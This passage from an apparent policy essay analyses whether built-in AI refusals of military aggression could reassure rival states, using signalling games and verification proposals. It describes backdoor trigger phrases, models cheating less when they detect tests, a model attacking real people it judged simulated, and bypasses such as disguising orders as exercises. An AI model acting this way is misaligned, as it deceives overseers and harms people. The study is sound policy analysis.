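The constraint also has sunk costs. A has to train and test the refusals, and it gives up some options that even a peaceful government might want, such as a first strike on an army that seems about to cross the border. A bears these costs whether or not it ever considers conquest. Strictly, the flexibility A will lose in later years is an instalment cost in Quek's scheme, as is the continuing expense of letting B check the system. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It listed sustained verification as an instalment cost, public commitments as tied hands, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost.

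If A could not attack without its AI and could never remove the constraint, B would be safe from invasion even if A were an aggressor, so A's type would matter much less. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for this kind of act, after which a state would find it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to destroy its rivals. But A's government can retrain its own models, so B still has to consider what sort of government would have installed the constraint.

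### When an aggressor would copy it

Whether an aggressor would install the constraint depends on how likely the constraint is to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reassuring B is worth 10 to A, whatever A's type, because A can spend less on arms and runs less risk of a war that nobody wants. The constraint lowers any state's payoff by 4. An aggressor gains a further 15 because B lowers its guard. But with probability q, the constraint still binds when the aggressor wants to attack, and the aggressor loses conquests worth 50.

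A security seeker gains 10 and loses 4, so it installs the constraint whatever the value of q. An aggressor gains 25 and loses 4 + 50q on average.

- At q = 0.5, the aggressor would pay 29 for a gain of 25, so it declines. Only security seekers install the constraint, and the types separate.
- At q = 0.2, the aggressor pays 14 for the same 25, so it copies. Both types install the constraint, and B can't tell them apart.

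The aggressor stops accepting the constraint at q = 0.42. A could not achieve the same result by raising the constraint's cost for everyone. If q stayed at 0.2 and the general cost rose from 4 to 12, an aggressor would bear a total cost of 22 and still come out ahead, while a security seeker would bear a cost of 12 for a gain of 10 and so reject the constraint. The constraint would then appeal only to aggressors, and once B understood this, it would no longer find the constraint reassuring. For the signal to work, the constraint has to hinder conquest while hindering everything else as little as possible.

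How high q must be also depends on how far B lowers its guard. If B relaxed so much that an aggressor would gain 30, q would have to be above 0.72 to keep aggressors from copying the constraint. If B relaxed cautiously and the aggressor gained only 5, q would only have to be above 0.22. So B can make A's constraint more informative by lowering its guard slowly, as long as it still relaxes enough to make the constraint worthwhile for a security seeker.

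The figure of 50 depends on how much A's army needs its AI. If A's officers could conquer almost as much using maps and older software, the constraint might deny them only 20. At q = 0.5, an aggressor would then accept a loss of 14 and copy the constraint, even though the constraint was as durable as before. B would have to look at the rest of A's forces to know which case applied.

An aggressor bases its decision on its own estimate of q. If A's engineers have hidden a way to switch off the refusals, A's government knows that q is close to zero, while B may believe it is 0.5. B would then mistake the refusals for a costly signal, even though they would barely constrain A. B therefore needs to know what A could secretly do to the system, which only some form of inspection is likely to reveal.

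According to Yoder, in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal their aims because they would rather press their demands now than reassure anyone. A government that plans to invade within months gains little from a reputation for restraint. The constraint is most likely to mislead B about a patient aggressor, one that can wait until its engineers have removed the refusals or its army no longer needs the system.

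### How much B should change its mind

In the example, all aggressors have the same payoffs and make the same choice. Real aggressors would differ in how much they want and how long they can wait, so only some would copy the constraint. Some security seekers would decline it because they feared being unable to pre-empt an attack. B would therefore have to work with probabilities, using Bayes' rule to calculate how far the evidence should change its belief.

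Suppose B initially believes there is a 0.3 chance that A is peaceful. Out of 100 states like A, B would then expect 30 to be security seekers and 70 to be aggressors. If 80 percent of the security seekers and 20 percent of the aggressors install the constraint, 24 security seekers and 14 aggressors will have it. So 24 of the 38 states with the constraint are peaceful, and when B sees that A has installed it, B's belief that A is peaceful should rise from 0.3 to about 0.63.

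If 70 percent of aggressors install the restraint, 49 aggressors have it, along with the same 24 security seekers. Only 24 of the 73 states that install it are then peaceful, so B's belief that A is peaceful should rise to just 0.33. B sees A do the same thing in both cases but learns almost nothing from it in the second.

| Security seekers that install it | Aggressors that install it | B's belief if A installs it | B's belief if A does not |
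|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.24 |

How much B revises its belief depends on the ratio between the two percentages in each row. A promise that every state would make leaves B's belief at 0.3. A security seeker is four times as likely as an aggressor to install the constraint in the first row, but only slightly more likely in the second. In the third row, many peaceful states find the constraint too dangerous, so the signal is weaker than in the first row even though aggressors adopt the constraint no more often. A constraint that still let A defend itself vigorously would be easier for security seekers to accept, so B could learn more from it.

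The payoffs in Kydd's game set the threshold for cooperating at 0.5, so a peaceful B would hold back its own programme at 0.63 and keep building at 0.33. The threshold would be higher if B had more to lose.

B's reaction then affects how many aggressors copy the constraint. If they all did, B would see no reason to lower its guard, and aggressors would accept the constraint's drawbacks for no benefit. Some would then stop copying, which would make the constraint somewhat informative again and copying more attractive. The same process produces the mixed outcome in Kydd's game, and it is one reason to expect that a share of aggressors, such as 20 or 70 percent, will copy instead of none or all.

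Declining the constraint is also informative. In the first row of the table, B's belief that A is peaceful falls to 0.10 if A doesn't install it. That would be unfair to a peaceful A that declined out of fear of B, and B's reaction might confirm that fear. Once the constraint was available and some states had adopted it, B would draw a conclusion even if A did nothing.

B also has to work out why A installed the constraint. Yoder argues that reassurance is often less effective because the receiver can't tell which issue motivated a cooperative act. A's generals may fear losing control of their own AI, or A's courts may have demanded the refusals. Aggressors could have such reasons almost as often as security seekers, and the percentages of each that install the constraint would then be close. B may also care less about invasion than about trade sanctions or interference in its elections,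 which the constraint doesn't prevent.

A could add a second signal, such as moving its armoured divisions back from the border. If a security seeker were also four times as likely as an aggressor to send this signal, and the two signals were independent, B's belief would rise from 0.63 to 0.87. But the signals probably wouldn't be independent, because an aggressor patient enough to live with the constraint for several years would probably be willing to move some tanks too. B should therefore revise its belief by less than the formula suggests.

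## What a rival would have to verify

The constraint is evidence of A's intentions only if A's engineers can't quietly switch it off. Before B can treat A as verifiably restrained, it has to believe five claims:

1. The model that B examined refuses to help start a war.
2. The model also refuses outside tests, when the orders are real.
3. A's forces use that model and no other version of it.
4. A will not alter it later.
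5. A has no unconstrained system elsewhere.

Patell and Guest distinguish more simply between AI systems a rival knows about and those it doesn't. They think claims about either are difficult to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. B can therefore verify a claim to a greater or lesser degree, and the evidence is much better for some of the five claims than for others.

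### Does the model refuse?

The easiest evidence to provide is a published model specification that includes the ban on helping with aggression. B could compare the model's behaviour with the text. Patell and Guest think such a document would send some signal even if officials could easily get round it. On its own, it is little better than a promise, and training does not always produce the behaviour developers specify.

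B would therefore want to test the model. Its testers could give the model hundreds of orders, from an open invasion to a "pre-emptive" strike on thin evidence, and count the refusals. A would not want to hand over the model's weights, and B would not want A to see the test orders in advance, because A could train the model to pass. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data from the other. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

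The joint work on testing that governments have announced is between friendly countries, which have no reason to fear invasion by one another. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute agreed to collaborate with its Australian counterpart on evaluating AI, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety.

A model that refuses requests from B's testers might still comply with requests from A's officers. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Safeguards are improving, since the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one. But a general staff preparing for war has months to look for a bypass. Its officers could describe the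 invasion of B as an exercise, or request the plan in pieces that each look harmless.

B's engineers might try to look inside the model instead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with inspecting nuclear missiles. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that distinguished them by their neutron emissions. Inspectors might likewise use physical measurements to check that a weapon could fire only in defence. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because methods for reverse-engineering a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. In their view, no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

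A's engineers could also plant a hidden trigger by training the model to refuse every aggressive order except one that contains a particular phrase. Testers who did not know the phrase would be very unlikely to type it by chance, so the model could pass thousands of tests and still plan the invasion when an order included the phrase.

### Does it refuse when the orders are real?

Even if A is honest, its model may behave differently after the test, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses published results from the American developer Anthropic's behavioural audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice,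 compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took an obvious opportunity to cheat in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, a military model that behaved like Fable 5.2 would refuse aggression more reliably when B's inspectors were testing it than when A's generals were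 using it.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A planning system that mistook a real invasion for a wargame could help with it even if nobody had tampered with the constraint.

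B would get better evidence by watching the model respond to real orders. Developers already use one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning. But according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. B faces a further difficulty because it could watch A's planning model at work only by reading A's war plans.

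### Is it the same model, and will it stay the same?

Even if B is satisfied with the model it tested, it still needs to know that A's headquarters run that model and not a copy without the refusals. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. If A's chips reported the fingerprint of the model they were running, B could check, without seeing the weights, that it matched the fingerprint of the model B had tested.

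B would need this check on every machine that runs the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of all the copies by using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring the data centre closely. That might suit a commercial developer, but armed forces want software aboard ships and in field headquarters that may lose contact with home.

B also has to keep checking, because A can retrain its model, which makes a clean inspection in March weak evidence about the model in April. The evidence on this claim largely determines what B should believe about q, the probability that the constraint still binds when an aggressor wants to attack.

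Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal for continuous checking. In this design, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work A had declared, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to.

B would then have to trust the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to establish that trust. A and B could adopt an existing design after an international review, but reviewers might miss a subtle backdoor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A and B could instead design a new processor together and justify each choice to the other.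 If they trusted each other too little for that, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed.

The factories would need supervision too. As one of several safeguards, Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. The sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one compromised device if A slipped 1,000 into production, but only about a 1 percent chance if A slipped in ten. Ten might be enough, because Aarne and Petrie note that even a few compromised chips would allow someone to break rules on fine-tuning, the further training that can remove a model's refusals. Extracting a powerful model from the system might take only one compromised chip.

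A's model might also refuse to plan an invasion but agree to help train a successor that would plan one. Patell and Guest discuss designing each model to refuse work on any successor that lacks the constraint. They expect this to be extremely difficult. They also warn that it could stop engineers from changing an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and that a government could use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

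### Is there another system somewhere?

B also has to rule out an unconstrained system that it has never heard of. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because the chips' supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also be located by timing their responses to servers around the world, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

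Once B knew where A's chips were, it would need to know what A was using them for. A could keep a register of each chip's work, and B could re-run part of that work in a data centre that both states trusted. The two states could also limit how much data flowed in and out of a group of chips, so that A could use the group to answer users' questions but could not use it efficiently in a large training run.

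Such methods are suited to detecting the training of a large new model, but A would probably use an altered copy of an existing model, which they are much less likely to detect. A could use a small number of chips to train the refusals out of a copy, or start from a model whose weights anyone can download. Chip tracking could still limit how many copies A ran in secret. But as Patell and Guest point out, it would not cover weapons that A had designed with help from its constrained AI and could use without that AI.

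Staff could tell a rival some of what it would not learn from inspecting the machines. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, and these methods have strong precedents. They would probably work less well in a state that imprisons engineers for talking to foreigners.

Most of the technical methods are still unfinished. The table gives published estimates of when they might be ready.

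| Method | What B would check | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Whether A has another system | Immediately, if A grants access |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Whether A has another system | Probably minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Matching the tested and deployed models | Whether A uses the model B tested | Minimal versions soon, but perhaps not secure against states |
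| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Whether A has swapped or altered the model | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| FlexHEGs in general | Whether A has swapped or altered the model | Perhaps "several years" |
| Models that refuse to violate agreements | Whether the model refuses | A few years of research for current systems; perhaps extremely difficult for future ones |

Scher and Thiergart made most of these estimates in November 2024. The estimate of "several years" comes from FlexHEG's own developers, and Patell and Guest were still quoting it in February 2026. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, but A may have good reasons to refuse it.

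### Why an honest state might turn inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal.

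Suppose A has promised to keep its constraint and B does the monitoring. If the discounting of future payoffs is left out, A has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that A's secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that B detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer A beyond what A would get if the deal collapsed, G is A's gain from succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 2 for k, B needs to detect only 11 percent of unfinished attempts if A has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, but 71 percent if A's chance is 30 percent.

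Retraining an AI is quick, so the constraint probably resembles the second case. B's position may be even worse than the formula indicates, because in Coe and Vaynman's model everyone knows as soon as the secret effort succeeds, whereas a retrained military AI could stay hidden until the invasion.

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring reveals nothing of military value besides whether A is complying, some level of inspection short of certainty will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because a deal saves both states the costs of arming and conflict. A deal is harder to reach when inspection also improves B's prospects in a war. If those prospects improve quickly as A opens up, any inspection thorough enough for B to trust A will also make B prefer to attack.

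Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and obstructed them for that reason. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear of spies may not have been its only motive for obstruction.

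Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The great powers had most success with limits on building battleships and other capital ships, which they could verify by espionage. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited arms that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little else.

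According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when the restricted item is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. A military planning model meets all of these conditions. Its training data might include A's war plans, and B's tests would show how the model distinguishes attack from defence. B could then keep its provocations just below the level at which the model would help A respond. B might also learn how to feed the model false reports that made A's defence look like aggression.

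A could protect itself by limiting what B learns from each inspection. For example, a sealed test could report only how many orders the model refused. Scher and Thiergart also discuss an AI examiner that could study a model without revealing sensitive information. Such tools would greatly ease the conflict between verification and secrecy, but the examiner would require favourable developments in AI, and both states would first have to trust it.

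### The "dead zone" and how to leave it

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how cooperation between states depends on the civilian uses of military technology. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they apply this approach to AI and argue that it lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors have to examine it closely. But AI is used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that close examination exposes many other secrets.

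Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but its range of uses is narrow, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors who examined an AI model's training data and how A used the model could learn about A's whole military. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Fujimoto and Benz point to a similar difficulty with biological weapons, for which decades of negotiation have produced no formal verification system, partly because most of the research also has civilian uses.

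Vaynman and Volpe propose making military versions of AI easy to recognise, rather than limiting AI itself. Military systems could carry verifiable digital watermarks, run on special hardware or operate on isolated networks. They could also be required to keep auditable records of their decisions. Vaynman and Volpe cite a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and keeping space launchers above ground. This let observers tell the two apart, although the superpowers had made those policy choices for other reasons.

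A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce the standards. Members could require other countries to comply before supplying them with military AI. Companies would have reason to join because governments are large customers and excluded companies could lose valuable markets. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states would still be tempted to cheat. For the cartel to work, nobody should be able to keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one, and compliance should not reveal companies' sensitive information.

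If A's military systems carried a distinctive watermark, B's inspectors could concentrate on the marked hardware, and an unmarked system in a command post would be evidence of cheating. Auditable records would also help B find out how A's model reaches its decisions. But the watermark would not show which orders the model refuses, and A could leave it off a secret copy.

Scher and Thiergart are less pessimistic about the dead zone. They think verifying many international AI agreements is probably feasible, given enough political will and some participation from the states being monitored. Vaynman and Volpe think the security risks of such openness will outweigh its benefits. The disagreement depends largely on whether hostile states can examine each other's systems without learning much else.

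### How much less than proof would do?

B can change its policy without proof of all five claims. In the earlier case, 80 percent of security seekers and 70 percent of aggressors install the constraint, so B's belief that A is peaceful rises only from 0.3 to 0.33. Suppose the aggressors' constraints are all fakes that they can switch off, and B's inspectors pass 90 percent of genuine constraints but only 40 percent of fakes. Out of 100 states like A, about 22 security seekers and 20 aggressors would pass. B's belief that a state that passed is peaceful should then be about 0.52, just above the 0.5 at which a peaceful B would hold back its own programme in Kydd's game. If the inspectors passed only 20 percent of fakes, it should be 0.69.

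An inspection that missed two fakes in five could therefore change B's decision. It might also discourage some aggressors from trying to pass, which would make a pass stronger evidence. But B doesn't know the rates. If hidden triggers let nearly 90 percent of fakes through, B would learn almost nothing from a pass.

All five claims also have to be true at once. Suppose B is 95 percent sure of each of the first four but only 50 percent sure that A has no other system, and treats the claims as independent. B should be about 41 percent sure that A is fully restrained. Becoming certain of the first four would raise that to only 50 percent, while becoming 70 percent sure of the last would raise it to 57 percent. B's inspectors should therefore concentrate on the claim B is least sure of. At present that probably means looking for altered or secret copies, although model behaviour is easier to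 test.

How much evidence B needs also depends on how frightened it was to begin with. Patell and Guest argue that a rival may already doubt that AI will allow anyone to dominate it, or that the leading state would want to. A modest increase in its confidence might then keep it from launching a preventive war. If B expects to catch up, the constraint might not have to be permanent either.

States have accepted very different amounts of checking. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman argues that changes in a rival's domestic politics, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings respond to the uncertainty by making agreements with light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. If B has long expected A to cheat, a published specification and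 a few joint tests are unlikely to satisfy it.

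## Why reassurance is harder when AI is shifting the balance of power

As a state grows more powerful, its threats become more credible but its reassurances become less so. Even a perfect inspection would show B only what A's constraint does now. If AI is making A stronger every year, B also has to judge how A will behave once it has pulled ahead, when A will have more to gain from breaking its word and less to fear.

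### Why threats are easier to believe

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it will fight unless the rival gives way. He finds three barriers that make reassurance harder but have little effect on threats.

The most important barrier for AI is that a rising aggressor gains by behaving well until it is strong. If it showed its aims while weak, a stronger rival might act to stop its rise. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, because cooperation kept its economy growing and delayed any attempt to contain it. The United States remained unsure of China's aims and hedged.

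Growing power makes a state's threats more credible but its reassurances less so. If A says this year that it will fight for a disputed island, B can expect A to be even readier to fight when it is stronger. But if A constrains its AI this year, when it is too weak to conquer B, it only rules out an invasion it would not have launched anyway. An aggressor could accept the constraint, let its lead grow undisturbed and remove the constraint in five years. The constraint would be better evidence if A kept it after becoming strong enough to attack, but B may not be willing to wait that long.

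Honest signals of peace also leave the sender exposed to states other than the one it is trying to reassure. Suppose A has another enemy, C, which seems to be preparing an attack. A system that refuses a doubtful pre-emptive strike on B will also refuse one on C, so even a peaceful A may hesitate to install it. A could limit the refusals to operations against B, but B would then be relying on a system that would attack other countries and made an exception only for B.

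Making the constraint mutual would reduce A's exposure, but it could also weaken the signal. Yoder points out that signing an arms agreement is good evidence of peaceful aims only if the agreement favours the other side, because an aggressor would also sign one that left it relatively stronger. If A had the larger conventional army, an aggressive A might gain from a constraint on both states' AI. The signal is also weak if the constraint gives up very little. Yoder notes that when defensive weapons are also the most efficient ones, moderately greedy states buy them too, and only the greediest reveal themselves by refusing. If A's AI were useful mainly in defence, most aggressors could accept the constraint.

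A state making a threat can often avoid this exposure by publicly tying its hands, because voters seem more willing to punish a broken threat than a broken assurance.

The remaining barrier is that rivals often cannot tell which issue a gesture concerns. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of trade routes or national identity. The United States cares a great deal about some of these and very little about others. A state with hostile aims will say that its assertiveness concerns something its rival can accept, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, states do better by being frank about their priorities. In the 1960s the United States made it known that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

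B may therefore wonder whether A has accepted the constraint because it respects B's borders or because it is busy with C. A rising state has limited means and pursues what it values most first, so A may turn to B's province once it has settled its quarrel with C. B could also wrongly see A as a threat, since A could be stubborn about one strait or island and still have no designs on B. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled repeatedly with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, but those disputes mattered far more to Washington than to London, and once they were resolved the two countries' goals were largely compatible.

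Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. A declining state can contain its rival to a limited extent whatever the rival does, so that an aggressor gains less by pretending to be peaceful. For instance, B might keep its border well defended and its own AI programme running at a moderate pace even after A's constraint passes inspection. B could also withdraw from a region where it had been holding A back and watch what A did there. That test would reveal more, but B would lose the region if A turned out to be an aggressor.

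### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest consider the extreme case, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that it could impose its will on all rivals without fear of effective retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might start a preventive war to stop it, and might even risk nuclear escalation. They ask how the leading state could convince its rivals that it would never use the advantage to threaten their survival.

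One difficulty is the "power-shift problem". State A's conduct today, while other states can still hurt it, may be weak evidence of how it will act when they can't. Penalties also become less of a deterrent. A fine that would cripple State A now might be easy to afford if AI made its economy ten times larger, and its allies' disapproval would matter less if it no longer needed them.

The other difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that A may stop being a security seeker before it gains its lead. An election could replace its leaders, or the same leaders could develop new ambitions as dominance became achievable. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies especially here, because nobody has ever held as much power as A would and B has no record to judge by. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy would help a little, since each round of talks would give B fresh evidence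 about A's aims, but they class private assurances as cheap talk.

### A game with a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest build these ideas into a game between two players, A and B. A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and only A knows whether it is a security seeker or an aggressor. A first chooses whether to send a signal of restraint. B then chooses whether to attack at once or wait. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

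Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 30 in a war now. An aggressor would gain 100 from dominance, a security seeker would gain nothing from it, and B would lose 200. If A has tied its hands, it incurs a penalty, m, for exploiting its advantage.

| Outcome | A, if a security seeker | A, if an aggressor | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks at once | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
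| B waits and A exploits its advantage | −m | 100 − m | −200 |

If the penalty is 60, an aggressor still gains 40 by breaking its word. If the penalty is 100 or more, the aggressor has nothing to gain, so it holds back and B can safely wait. Both types of A send the signal, because B would attack without it. B therefore never learns which type it faces (a pooling outcome), but it doesn't need to know because neither type will attack.

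The signal does not separate the types in this version of the game. An aggressor that declined to signal would reveal itself, and B would attack, leaving it with −30. By signalling, it can get at least 0, since it can always hold back later. So the aggressor copies the signal however large the penalty is. In the earlier example, some aggressors declined the constraint because the worst B would do in response was keep up its guard. An aggressor has a much stronger reason to copy the signal when B would otherwise attack.

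The game also shows numerically why sunk costs reassure poorly. An aggressor that avoids war goes on to gain 100, whereas war would mean a loss of 30, so it would accept a sunk cost of up to 130 to avoid war. A security seeker would accept no more than 30. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressor would also deter the security seeker, so B learns nothing from seeing A accept one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs, which A recovers only by keeping its word, work like tied hands and must also reach 100.

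Patell and Guest then add a condition under which the types do separate. An aggressor might suffer a loss, r, from leaving its advantage unused, for example because it fears the day when B develops powerful AI of its own. The aggressor declines to signal if it prefers war now to giving its word and then either breaking or keeping it. With the numbers above, that requires a penalty of at least 130 and an r of at least 30. Only a very anxious aggressor fits this description, and B attacks once it has identified one, whereas the pooling outcome keeps the peace with both types even though B learns less.

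The risk of type shift also has a threshold. Suppose B is sure that A is a security seeker today, but thinks there is a probability p that A will turn aggressor and exploit its advantage. B expects to lose 200p by waiting and 30 by attacking, so it waits only if p is no more than 0.15. Patell and Guest present type shift as a way the tied-hands result can fail. But in their game, a penalty of 100 would also stop a government that had only recently turned aggressive. The threshold matters when B is relying on A's good character, or when a later government wants dominance so much that the penalty doesn't deter it.

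The game assumes that A can break its commitment by accepting a penalty, but an anti-aggression constraint might also stop the attack. If it had a 90 percent chance of doing so, an aggressor's expected gain would fall from 100 to 10, and a penalty of 10 for trying would be enough to offset it. B's expected loss would fall from 200 to 20, which is less than the 30 it would lose by going to war, so B would do better to wait even if it were certain that A was an aggressor. In this example, waiting is better for B if the constraint has more than an 85 percent chance of stopping an attack. But the constraint has to be that strong when A has its advantage, and by then A may also have much better AI to help it remove the refusals.

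### Remedies and their flaws

A can therefore try to raise the penalty for attacking until it matches the gain, or try to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest discuss measures of both kinds.

The simplest option is to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications of A's models. A could make cheating somewhat harder by changing the specification only in public, auditing any removal of the models' refusals, and restricting access to altered models. Officials who wanted to cheat would then have more to explain, but an aggressor with 100 to gain would accept that. Laws that give a parliament more say over war have a similar weakness. A 2014 American bill on consulting Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A first strike run by AI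 might not meet that definition, since it could be over in days and involve no soldiers.

A foreclosure guarantee would rule out attack altogether. If state A tried to build AI that lacked dangerous abilities, the ability to design weapons might still emerge from general scientific skill, so engineers would have to remove it deliberately. If A relied on refusals instead, its AI would also have to refuse to help with much useful research that could lead to weapons, and a peaceful state would have little reason to agree to that.

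Other remedies apply to the weapons themselves. An active shield, an idea Patell and Guest take from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have reason to fool its attack detection. A's officers could feed it false evidence to unlock it for a first strike, and B could disguise a real attack so that it stayed locked. When the two states negotiated the unlocking rule, each would favour conditions that it privately knew how to fake. Active shields would also have to make up a large share of A's arsenal, or A could attack with its other weapons.

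Geofencing, which confines a weapon to certain places, requires a much easier judgement. A missile that disabled itself on entering B's airspace would only have to detect its location, not determine who had started the war. Patell and Guest think such limits would be easier to agree on and harder to deceive, though not immune to tampering. But A could not use the missile to strike back at B, which an anti-aggression constraint is meant to allow.

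With escrow, A would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. If A got them back on a fixed date, it could attack the day after. Patell and Guest therefore suggest assets that A could use while they stayed in escrow indefinitely, such as AI chips that A operates remotely in a country it doesn't control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if A broke its word. Deciding how much A should stake is harder. A stake large enough to deter an aggressor might be politically impossible, and economic growth could make it trivial later. Patell and Guest speculate about using prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant. A might also use its new power to take the assets back, although it would then have to strike the host and B at once.

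Automatic degradation would not need the host. If sensors detected a first strike by A, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of A's own assets, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The danger for A is that a false alarm could trigger the mechanism, and B might try to cause one. An override would protect A from false alarms, but A could also use it when launching a real first strike.

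A could build successor systems without active shields or automatic degradation, just as it could build them without the constraint itself. Patell and Guest suggest that the degradation mechanism could also guard against this by locking A's existing assets if A were caught building AI outside the scheme, though someone would still have to catch A.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and they are not sure it should. They put more hope in combining several milder measures, none of which would be enough alone.

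### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The prize of 100 depends on A being able to dominate B and escape retaliation. James Fearon doubts that A could do this if B has well-protected nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that A would need either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to provide either.

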